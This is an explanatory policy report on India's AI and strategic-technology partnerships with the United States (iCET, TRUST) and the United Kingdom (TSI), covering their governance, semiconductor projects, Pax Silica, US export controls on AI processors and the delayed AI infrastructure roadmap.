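# India's AI technology partnerships with the United States and the United Kingdom: iCET, TRUST and the Technology Security Initiative

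## What the partnerships are and how they are run

India has partnerships with the United States and the United Kingdom that cover artificial intelligence, chips, quantum computing and other technologies that the governments regard as strategic. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the US partnership in May 2022 as the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), and their national security advisers launched it in Washington on 31 January 2023. On 13 February 2025 President Donald Trump and Modi replaced it with TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". India and the United Kingdom launched their partnership, the Technology Security Initiative (TSI), on 24 July 2024.

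National security advisers (NSAs), who coordinate their governments' security policy, run both partnerships. This is unusual, because science ministries normally handle science cooperation between countries. In May 2025 these were India's only two such arrangements, according to *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank. The paper also describes how the TSI grew out of iCET. On the way home from the iCET launch, India's NSA, Ajit Doval, stopped in London to see his British counterpart, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, broke protocol to drop in on the meeting. The British side liked the US-India arrangement, and the TSI largely follows it.

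The founding texts of all three partnerships are public. The White House issued a fact sheet on iCET on the day of the first meeting. TRUST takes up a few paragraphs of a long statement by the two leaders, posted on Modi's website as *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (narendramodi.in, 2025). The UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024) covers the TSI.

| | iCET | TRUST | TSI |
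|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | India, United States | India, United States | India, United Kingdom |
| Launch | January 2023 | February 2025 | July 2024 |
| Main fields | AI, quantum, high-performance computing, semiconductors, defence, space, telecoms | AI, semiconductors, quantum, biotechnology, defence, energy, space, and supply chains for minerals and medicines | Telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum, biotechnology and health technology, advanced materials |
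| Leadership in the founding text | The two NSAs | Not stated | The two NSAs, with reviews by their deputies every six months |

None of these texts is a treaty. No court can enforce them, and a government that fails to keep a promise faces no penalty. In the TSI factsheet, the two sides often say only that they "will explore" or "will work towards" something, and the UK government describes the TSI as "a strong signal of intent". In January 2023, India and the United States looked forward to a second iCET meeting in New Delhi later that year, but it did not take place until June 2024, as Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) report in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, the longest public assessment of the initiative.

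The wording of fact sheets and joint statements still matters to the people who have to act on it. One negotiator told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that the lines in a fact sheet "are hard-won words", because whatever gets into one becomes policy. Officials also admitted to them that there is pressure to pad such texts, because a joint statement with more in it looks better.

The partnerships mostly have no budget of their own, and their money tends to come from existing funds. For instance, a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technology came under an India–US science endowment. Participants at a London discussion told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the TSI needed stable long-term funding.

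### The working cycle

The national security advisers begin by setting priorities. When India's Ajit Doval and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, held the first iCET meeting, the US delegation included the head of NASA, the director of the National Science Foundation and senior officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments. The Indian delegation included the heads of the space agency and the defence research organisation, the top telecoms official and people from the electronics and IT ministry. The meeting brought these bodies together, and several of them may need to agree on a question such as whether to export a sensitive component.

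Ministries and agencies then do the work. Under iCET, the Indian and US national security councils coordinated them. The TSI divides the work more explicitly, with lead ministries for each of its seven fields. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handle both AI and semiconductors, through a technology dialogue that already existed. The British department appears in six of the seven fields, while India's work is split among five ministries and departments, so India has more internal coordination to do. A separate channel, led on the Indian side by the foreign ministry, deals with licensing and regulatory problems that hold up trade in these technologies.

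Companies and universities are involved early because they own most of the technology. The day before the first iCET meeting, more than 40 chief executives, university presidents and other figures met Sullivan, Doval and the US commerce secretary. American and Indian chip-industry associations set up a task force to advise both governments. In the TSI factsheet, the British and Indian governments promised "a channel for industry and academia". In June 2026 Nasscom, the trade body of India's IT industry, formed a council to advise India's High Commission in London on the technology partnership, as IANS reported in *Nasscom forms Technology Advisory Council to boost India-UK tech partnership* (2026).

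The TSI's deputy NSAs are supposed to review progress every six months. They first met on schedule, in London at the end of January 2025, six months after the launch. iCET's main reviews were meetings of the NSAs themselves. Sullivan took a delegation to New Delhi in June 2024 and returned in January 2025, two weeks before the Biden administration left office. The June 2024 review came with a new joint fact sheet, which listed what the two sides had done and added new promises, including a biotechnology programme and defence chips. Those promises became the agenda for the next round.

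### Did iCET force decisions?

Chaudhuri and Bhandari think this cycle made both bureaucracies do things they would otherwise have put off, and they call iCET's promises a "forcing function". Their best example on the Indian side is a tax agreement with Micron, an American chipmaker that was planning a plant in Gujarat. Micron wanted certainty about how India would tax its cross-border dealings, and got the agreement in less than six months. Comparable cases typically take up to six years.

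They point to export controls on the American side, which require a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. In June 2023 the two governments opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue on these controls. American licensing officials ran workshops for Indian firms, and some Indian entrepreneurs then got licences in three to four months instead of the usual year or more.

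A jet engine deal is a better test than either, because the White House's written promise can be compared with the dates of what followed. In its January 2023 fact sheet, the White House acknowledged an application from General Electric to produce engines jointly with India and promised "an expeditious review". On 22 June, during Modi's state visit to Washington, the company signed a memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics, India's state-owned aircraft maker. The State Department notified Congress on 28 July, and by the end of August the thirty-day period for objections had passed without one. The deal, which reportedly included technology Washington had once withheld, was cleared seven months after the promise.

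So the American government decided fairly quickly, but it is harder to say how much iCET contributed. The engine deal was older than iCET, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari decline to guess what would have happened without the initiative. They apply the phrase "forcing function" to Modi's state visit as well, and that visit would have put pressure on officials with or without iCET. In October 2024, more than a year after clearance, the two companies had no contract and were still negotiating the terms of joint production. iCET seems to have been useful in getting the deal through government and much less useful in the companies' negotiations.

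Chaudhuri and Bhandari hosted some of the iCET meetings and describe their method as "participant observation", which gave them unusual access and some stake in the result. They nonetheless acknowledge that they had seen little happen on AI beyond meetings of officials with outside experts. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put India in the second tier of a new worldwide rule on exports of AI computing power. Chaudhuri (2025) wrote in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?* that India's supporters in the White House had argued against this and lost. He added that Indians had expected iCET to be a "business class corridor" but received lower-priority treatment.

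iCET depended on the personal commitment of a few officials working in a deliberately loose structure. Chaudhuri and Bhandari also warned in October 2024 that it would be at risk when those officials moved on, and Sullivan, who was one of them, left office three months later.

### From iCET to TRUST

Carnegie India (2025) called TRUST "essentially a rebranded iCET", and the list of technologies supports that description. The surrounding language changed more. In 2023 the two governments affirmed that "shared democratic values and respect for universal human rights" should shape how people design and use technology, and they wanted AI standards to match those values. The TRUST paragraphs include neither point. Trump and Modi mention freedom, human rights and pluralism at the start of the joint statement, but only to describe their countries, without linking these values to technology.

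The joint statement introduced the vocabulary of security and investment. The leaders want to encourage "verified technology vendors", meaning suppliers that both governments trust, and to ensure that "sensitive technologies are protected". Their central promise is a roadmap for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India. The statement also adds ingredients for medicines and the recovery of minerals from industrial waste. It sets more deadlines too, and Chaudhuri counts five places where the leaders promise something for "this year".

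American officials told him that TRUST was only about the bilateral relationship, and they avoided mentioning China. But in the text, the leaders resolve to counter "unfair practices in export controls by third parties" who exploit concentrated supply chains, which probably refers to China.

The founding text does not specify who would run TRUST. Chaudhuri complained in April 2025 that nothing public suggested the NSAs would stay in charge, and that there was talk of handing the work to their deputies. He thought that would be a mistake, since fragmented bureaucracies needed a signal from the top. A visit by the American NSA that might have settled the matter had just fallen through.

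The US and Indian national security advisors (NSAs) jointly steer TRUST, according to *US - India TRUST Initiative*, a page from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. In May 2026 Doval discussed TRUST in New Delhi with Marco Rubio, who is both US secretary of state and NSA. India's foreign ministry called them "the two National Security Advisors", according to News On AIR's *NSA Doval, US Secretary of State Rubio discuss defence, security* (2026).

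The complaint about leadership is settled, but staffing at lower levels looks worse. About six months after TRUST's launch, ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST* described a shortage of officials to do the work, because the State Department and the National Security Council had both closed the technology offices responsible. The gap was apparently still a concern in October 2026, when a National Security Council team was likely to visit India to "revive tech ties", according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit* (2026). There is little sign that TRUST has regained the staff that iCET had.

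### Tariffs, trade talks and the British track

Trade disputes did much to weaken the partnership with the United States. The leaders had planned the first part of a trade agreement for autumn 2025, and Chaudhuri warned early on that the rest of their statement depended on it. That summer, Trump doubled tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent to punish India for buying Russian oil. Al Jazeera's *Marco Rubio visits India* describes the dispute as close to a crisis. ORF America wrote that TRUST had "withered as rapidly as the bilateral partnership".

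In early September 2025 Modi sent Doval to Washington to tell Rubio that India wanted to resume negotiations, as Bloomberg reported in *India Made Long Push With Trump Behind Scenes to Clinch US Deal* (2026). The official responsible for TRUST in India was therefore also trying to settle the dispute that had stalled it. The two governments agreed on the first phase of a trade pact in February 2026. The US Supreme Court then struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, and negotiations were still under way in May, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Delegation Likely to Visit India as Pact Talks Advance* (2026).

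Rubio visited India that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Marco Rubio Goes to India in Repair Mode* judged at the time that the relationship "appears rudderless". In June the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, expected a trade deal within months and a visit by Trump in early 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump to visit India in early 2027* (2026). Officials had once hoped for that visit in late 2025. Rubio returned in October. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the trade agreement was in its final stages but challenges remained, according to a headline carried with INDIA New England News' *Rubio's India Visit Strengthens Strategic Ties, Builds Momentum for Cooperation* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg is the next American visitor, due from 5 to 7 December 2026. He is coming mainly on business for Pax Silica, a separate US-led supply-chain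 group, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026).

The British partnership has been calmer. In July 2025 Modi and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a trade agreement and adopted Vision 2035, a ten-year plan for relations between the countries. British MPs debated the TSI in April 2026 in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. The foreign ministers reviewed progress on Vision 2035 in June, as Jacob (2026) reported in *EAM Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secy Cooper launch initiatives on critical minerals*. The trade agreement has been in force since 15 July 2026. The two NSAs also agreed on the TSI's next phase in 2026.

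Chaudhuri and colleagues argued in May 2025 that the TSI lacked political drive. They said it seemed to run "at the administrative level", without a strategic purpose as clear as iCET's, and risked becoming another science-and-technology link of the kind both countries already have with many others. Much of the contact since then fits that description. In June 2026 India's High Commissioner and the British science department discussed AI and research, according to IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026). In December the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about linking British research to India's semiconductor programme, according to Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026).

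However, administrative routine can help a partnership survive a change of government. British officials prepared the TSI under Sunak's Conservative government, and Labour launched it less than three weeks after taking office, with the national security advisers in charge and a ministry assigned to each field.

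## Semiconductors: factories, skills and supply chains

Companies make chips in three stages. Engineers first design the circuit. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds many copies of it in layers on a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. An assembly and test plant cuts up the wafer, seals each chip in a package with electrical connections, and checks that it works. This last stage, often called packaging, is cheaper and simpler than fabrication, so countries new to the industry tend to start with it.

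India, too, has started with packaging. The India Semiconductor Mission, the government body that subsidises chip plants, had approved twelve plants by July 2026, with a planned investment of more than 1.64 trillion rupees (about $17 billion), according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. Nine are packaging plants. The other three are fabs: one for ordinary silicon chips, one for silicon carbide chips and one for displays that use gallium nitride. Five of the twelve were in commercial production by 17 September, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). Prime Minister Modi opened the latest two that day (Kumar, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*, 2026). All five do packaging, so none of the approved fabs was producing commercially by then.

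None of the twelve plants will make the advanced processors that train AI models. Packaging plants only finish chips made in a fab. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride withstand high voltages and heat well, but nobody builds AI processors from them. The one silicon fab, which Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, will make chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. Taiwan's TSMC was mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in 2011, and it makes today's leading AI processors with processes it labels 5 nanometres or smaller. Some memory packaged in India and some Indian power chips may end up in AI data centres, but the processors will still come from abroad, subject to American export rules.

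### What iCET contributed

iCET's chip plans were modest from the start. In the January 2023 fact sheet, the two governments promised to encourage joint ventures in India on packaging and on "mature technology nodes", meaning older generations of chips. Cars, appliances and weapons all use such chips in large numbers. Later fact sheets listed more and more chip projects, but companies had decided on most of them and the governments did the announcing.

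| Commitment | Stage | Who decided on it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment, 2023–24 | All three | Two trade associations, with both governments' backing |
| Micron plant in Gujarat | Assembly and testing | Micron, with Indian subsidies |
| Applied Materials centre | Equipment for fabrication | Applied Materials |
| Lam Research training scheme | Skills, mainly for fabrication | Lam Research |
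| GlobalFoundries centre in Kolkata | Research and development | GlobalFoundries |
| 3rdiTech plant | Fabrication | 3rdiTech and its partner Bharat Semi, with both governments |

Of these items, the readiness assessment is the most directly attributable to iCET. The task force set up by the American and Indian chip associations was to identify which parts of the industry India could take on soon and which would take longer. According to the White House (2023), the associations released an interim version in June 2023. They had finished the assessment by June 2024, too late to shape the first big decisions. Micron's plant appeared in the same fact sheet as the interim version, and by February 2024 India had also approved a Tata packaging plant in Assam, with a capacity of 48 million chips a day according to India Briefing.

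Micron's plant at Sanand in Gujarat is the biggest success of the iCET years. The plant, which assembles and tests memory chips, has a total cost of $2.75 billion. Micron promised more than $800 million of this, and the Indian and Gujarat governments agreed to pay most of the total from subsidy schemes that did not depend on iCET. According to the India Semiconductor Mission, commercial production began in February 2026, two years and eight months after the plant was announced. iCET probably helped with the tax agreement and gave the US and Indian governments a reason to keep the project moving, but Micron itself made the decision to invest.

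The two other American investments of June 2023 were even less like government projects. Applied Materials, which makes the machines that fabs use, planned a $400 million engineering centre, according to Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site. Lam Research, another equipment maker, said it would train 60,000 Indian engineers with its "Semiverse Solution", software that simulates chip-making so that students can practise without a fab. The White House fact sheet does not give a deadline for the training or define a trained engineer. The figure is hard to judge because an online module and a year in a laboratory could both count.

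In PMIndia's *Joint Fact Sheet* of September 2024, Biden and Modi added a GlobalFoundries research and development centre in Kolkata to their list of joint semiconductor projects. They also noted that GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, planned to "explore" manufacturing partnerships in India. They welcomed a partnership between the US State Department and the India Semiconductor Mission under an American fund for technology security. The two governments had already signed a memorandum on chip supply chains in 2023. Government agreements like these produced further talks and studies, while the factories depended on companies and Indian subsidies.

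### The 3rdiTech plant

The governments were much more closely involved in a plant planned by 3rdiTech, an Indian startup. It was to make chips from compound semiconductors, which consist of two or more elements. Some would be infrared chips, which detect heat and are used in night vision and missile guidance. Others would be gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips, which are used in radar and power electronics. All of these have military uses, so the United States controls the export of much of the know-how for making them.

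The project began with two smaller arrangements at the iCET meeting of June 2024, and neither announcement included a factory. The White House announced that General Atomics, an American maker of military drones, would work with 3rdiTech to design and manufacture chips for precision-guided ammunition and other military electronics. The US Space Force also started a partnership with 3rdiTech and another Indian startup, 114ai. The partnership covered the manufacture of infrared sensor chips.

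Three months later, in their September 2024 fact sheet, Biden and Modi hailed a "watershed arrangement" for a new fab, since named Shakti. The India Semiconductor Mission would support it, as would a technology partnership between 3rdiTech, Bharat Semi and the US Space Force. General Atomics was no longer among the named partners. The leaders specified the three kinds of chip the fab would make but gave no cost, site or opening date.

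The US government then had to approve the technology's export. In January 2025, at the last iCET meeting, Sullivan and Doval described the US government as "favorably reviewing" export licences and a technical assistance agreement, which allows an American organisation to share defence know-how with a foreign partner. The White House text does not record that any licence had been issued.

Two years after the leaders' announcement, Shakti still appears to be a plan, and it seems to have stalled on the Indian side. The India Semiconductor Mission had approved twelve plants by July 2026, and the total was the same in September. The approved plants include a silicon carbide fab and a gallium nitride display fab, but both belong to other companies, and neither 3rdiTech nor Bharat Semi is on the list. The project could in theory go ahead with other money, but the mission's support was half of what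 was supposed to make it possible.

This is a poor result for the chip project that the two governments had put the most political effort into. The project needed American licences and an Indian subsidy at the same time, while Micron, which was bringing its own technology to a packaging plant, mainly needed the subsidy and a tax agreement. The change of administration in Washington may also have hurt the project, since the Space Force partnership was arranged under Biden.

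### TRUST's supply chains and Pax Silica

In February 2025, Trump and Modi committed their governments under TRUST to building trusted supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals, advanced materials and medicines, but they did not say how much India would produce or by when. The chip and mineral parts of that commitment have since moved largely into Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group.

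Pax Silica started without India. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, covers the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and share technology with trusted partners. They say they "seek", "support" and "encourage" these aims, but they set no targets.

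India signed up to Pax Silica, a US semiconductor alliance, on 20 February 2026. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, treated the signing as part of a thaw after the tariff dispute. Raja Mohan (2026) argued in *India and the United States* that it helped to renew the technology relationship "after the turbulence of 2025". In a joint statement on AI, carried by Kerala Kaumudi, the two countries described their plans as "echoing the vision" of TRUST and acknowledged that Pax Silica's principles were relevant to their partnership. The plans include joint research projects on energy, critical minerals, workforces and "trusted semiconductor ecosystems", according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*.

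Four months later, India's position looked less special, because much of the language it had obtained in a bilateral statement was offered to every participant at the second Pax Silica summit. At the summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India was one of them. Part of the text, which the ministry has published, is almost word for word what India and the United States had agreed in February. Both versions describe minerals, energy, computing power and chip manufacturing as the "physical backbone" of AI. The main change in that passage is that "free enterprise" became "innovation,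 and fair competition".

American officials also announced several measures at the summit, including $50 million in foreign assistance, a workforce programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School, and Pax Pass, a platform to speed up the movement of valuable AI supply-chain goods, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The founding declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

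Funding for Pax Silica is less clear. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article from a small American news site, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department also invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, which would begin in Panama. Even the full $250 million would be small by the industry's standards, covering less than a tenth of the cost of Micron's packaging plant.

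### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined the seven founding countries. The declaration is more about protecting technology than producing it. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it covers "sensitive technologies", such as chip-making know-how that a hostile government could steal and use, and "critical infrastructure", such as ports, power grids and communications networks.

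The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- AI security and resilience

The State Department called the declaration "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it". That description is generous, since the declaration's working groups were still proposals. The third and fourth groups are the most relevant to chips. If they start work, they could give India a regular forum for raising supply problems with Japan and South Korea, which have far larger chip industries.

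The declaration's signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national rules, including India's, that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". India has long wanted more technology from the United States, and the 3rdiTech licences show how much its access depends on American officials trusting the recipient. Stricter protection in India would strengthen its case for such licences but would not oblige Washington to grant them.

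*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, defends the group but notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. From India's point of view, the first two complaints seem fair so far. The timing of two chip projects does not support the claim by IANS (2026) in June that cooperation with the United States on chips and AI had "rapidly evolved from strategic dialogue to industrial execution", with TRUST and Pax Silica as its anchors. The largest American chip project in India, Micron's, dates from 2023, before either existed. A newer one, a packaging plant using technology from the American company 3D Glass Solutions, broke ground in Odisha in April 2026, but India had approved it in August 2025, when TRUST was barely functioning and Pax Silica had not begun.

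### The British chip agenda

Before they joined Pax Silica, Britain and India set out their own chip agenda in the TSI. Britain has few large fabs, but it is strong in chip design, where Cambridge-based Arm is the best-known company, and in research on compound semiconductors. In the 2024 factsheet, the two governments therefore concentrated on joint research in design, compound semiconductors and advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one package. They also planned work on hardware security (chips that resist tampering), exchanges to train workers, trade missions, and expert consultations on shortages of materials and components.

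India and the UK named no project, budget or date for their semiconductor work under the TSI. These commitments are looser than those in some other parts of the initiative, such as telecoms, where the UK government named laboratories and funders and set 2024 as the start of a joint research programme.

The agenda had few visible results by December 2026. In an interview carried by Webindia123 that month, Narayan, the British AI minister, described chips as a focus but named no joint project, so there was probably none to announce.

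The best example of British-Indian chip cooperation is a commercial project between SiCSem, an Indian company, and Clas-SiC, a Scottish wafer maker. They are working on the silicon carbide fab among India's twelve approved plants, which the Indian cabinet approved in August 2025, according to PMIndia. The fab is planned for a site near Bhubaneswar in Odisha, where it would process 60,000 wafers a year and package the chips. In September 2026 a committee cleared the project for a special economic zone, with an investment of 34 billion rupees (about $355 million) and some 1,270 direct jobs (Hsiao, 2026, *India's Eastern state clears SiCSem's SiC unit in SEZ*).

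The plant closely matches the TSI's interest in compound semiconductors, but there is no good evidence that the TSI led to it. It has got further than Shakti, which was also meant to make silicon carbide chips and had the backing of a president and a prime minister. SiCSem's chips are mainly for civilian uses, which may have made the technology easier to share.

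## Computing power, joint research and business use of AI

India will keep importing its AI processors for years, and American companies design nearly all the best ones. Typically, Nvidia in California designs the processor, TSMC in Taiwan makes it, and a server maker installs it in a machine, often alongside seven others. A cloud company or distributor then ships the servers to a data centre in a city such as Mumbai, and customers rent them over the internet. The processor may reach India without entering the United States.

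Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can require licences for chips made abroad if they depend on American technology. The version for AI processors covers shipments to any country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, can therefore require a licence when a processor leaves Taiwan, when a reseller moves it to another country, or when it changes hands within India. Since November 2026, the need for a licence can also depend on who the data centre's customers are.

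Chip sellers also impose their own checks. That month they warned "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI processors, against serving Chinese firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). Nvidia then said it would require some cloud providers abroad to track where their chips are, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* (2026) reported. An Indian buyer may therefore face conditions from its supplier even when it needs no licence.

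### The export rules and India's place in them

iCET began with a promise to make this trade easier. In January 2023 the American side undertook to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computing technology and source code to India. Biden repeated the commitment to Modi that June, in the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023). He could not promise more than an effort, since Congress would have to agree.

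In January 2025 the United States moved to limit India's access to AI processors, which American companies could until then generally ship there without a licence. On 6 January, at the last iCET meeting, the two national security advisers were still planning a joint framework for AI investment and for protecting AI technology as it spread, according to the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025). A week later BIS published its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, would have had largely free access to AI processors, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had almost none. India was in the second tier, with most other countries, and would have faced limits on quantity.

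According to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), the rule would have capped India's imports at about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual kind of AI processor. The cap was based on computing power, so for the newest chips it would have been closer to 17,000. The rule would also have barred any large American cloud company from putting more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country. An American chip executive expected India to reach the 50,000 cap soon.

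Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. India had lobbied against its treatment under the rule, and in February the two leaders had promised under TRUST to "redouble efforts to address export controls". But chip companies and other American partners had also protested, so TRUST probably contributed only a little to the decision.

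BIS sent a draft of the simpler rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the old rule remained formally in place but was not enforced. In May BIS reminded companies that an older control still applied, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced processors wherever it operates, including in India. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described widespread confusion in the industry about this requirement.

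The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule, including India's second-tier status. It restored licence requirements for three groups of countries that the United States considers risky, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American policy researcher, said the Southeast Asian countries were added because they had served as transit points for chips bound for China, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). India is not among the five added countries or in any of the three risk groups, so an Indian company can buy Nvidia's processors for a data centre in India without a country-based licence.

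The new rule does require a licence anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the processors will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

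India has fared well, although its partnerships may not be the reason. In March 2026 Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Pax Silica as a "volte-face" from the tiers of 2025, because it offered trusted partners the full range of American AI technology. But BIS put Singapore on the November list even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica. India's advantage seems to be that it has not become a major route for chips to China, and it could lose that advantage if smugglers or Chinese tenants moved there. The rule is also interim, and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

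### The missing roadmap

Under TRUST, Trump and Modi promised a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure" by the end of 2025. The two governments were to work with companies to identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting large American-origin AI infrastructure in India, and to set milestones. News reports in June 2026 still described the roadmap as being developed, and neither government appears to have published it since, which leaves TRUST's central AI promise almost a year late. INDIA New England News' *US Calls India an 'Extraordinary Opportunity' for AI Cooperation* (2026) reported in September that American officials were still talking about an "extraordinary opportunity" for AI cooperation.

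One obstacle it was supposed to cover is financing. AI processors are expensive and lose value quickly, which makes them poor security for a loan. India's 2026 budget tries to help with a 21-year tax holiday for foreign investment in data centres, according to the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, a set of proposals from two Washington think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project and ORF America. The largest American companies seem able to find the money. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) put India's pipeline of data-centre investment at $160 billion, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the investors. Smaller Indian companies are more likely to need help with financing.

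A data centre developer needs approvals for at least land, water, power and construction, and has to deal with central and state authorities. Transformers, which convert electricity to the right voltage, are in short supply.

Electricity may be the hardest problem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need up to 35 megawatts day and night, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Chaudhuri and Mohanty blamed poor distribution, a narrow range of energy sources and caps on the use of green energy. At the April 2025 meeting they reported on, some participants suggested small nuclear reactors, but these take six to seven years to build.

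A data centre also needs fast links to customers abroad, and undersea cables carry most of that traffic. The TRUST statement on narendramodi.in welcomed Meta's plan for a cable of more than 50,000 kilometres connecting five continents, but Meta is paying for the cable and announced it before the roadmap had a first draft. The US ambassador was still promoting undersea cables as part of TRUST in September 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *क्या है ट्रस्ट* (2026).

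Outside experts have meanwhile written much of what a roadmap might contain.

| Obstacle | Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025 | SCSP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to processors | Set import caps by population, AI use and friendliness to the United States | Export refurbished American GPUs, three to five years old |
| Financing | Loans from public banks for GPUs, plus money from the US development finance agency | A joint programme of that agency, both countries' export-import banks and an Indian state-backed fund |
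| Building | One office for all permits | One office for all permits, with a fast track for trusted American partners |
| Powering | Zones with stable supply, geothermal energy, American gas, Indian-made transformers | Joint financing for power and cooling |
| Connecting | No specific proposal | Joint financing for undersea cables |

The first of these proposals is out of date because the 2025 rule has ended. The single permit office looks easiest to set up, since both groups want it and India could create it without the United States, though India's state governments would have to cooperate.

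The idea of using refurbished GPUs is more doubtful. SCSP argues that the newest chips are too expensive for many public uses, such as education and farming, and that older ones would be good enough. American companies could sell hardware they no longer want. But the A100, one of the two chips SCSP suggests, uses nearly twice as much electricity as an H100 for the same work, according to Nvidia's specifications. Power is already a bottleneck in India, and higher electricity costs could outweigh the savings on the purchase price.

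Both sides would gain from solving these problems. India would get computing power, construction and better access for its researchers and startups. American companies would get a very large market, and Washington would see India run its AI on American technology instead of Chinese. According to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, that last aim has been official policy since July 2025, when Trump set up a programme to export the "American AI stack" of chips, servers, models and related software. SCSP would go further and have the two countries jointly export such systems to other countries.

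### The AI Opportunity Partnership

In place of the roadmap, the two governments signed another statement, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They signed it on the day India joined Pax Silica and attached it to that group's declaration. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, signed alongside Ambassador Gor and Under Secretary Helberg, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026).

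The United States and India make the same commitments. Both promise to "adopt and mainstream" regulation that encourages innovation and investment, according to a text that Helberg posted and Asianet Newsable quoted in *US-India champion pro-innovation AI approach, sign key partnership*. Besides the joint research on energy, minerals and chips, they want to make cross-border venture capital investment and research partnerships easier.

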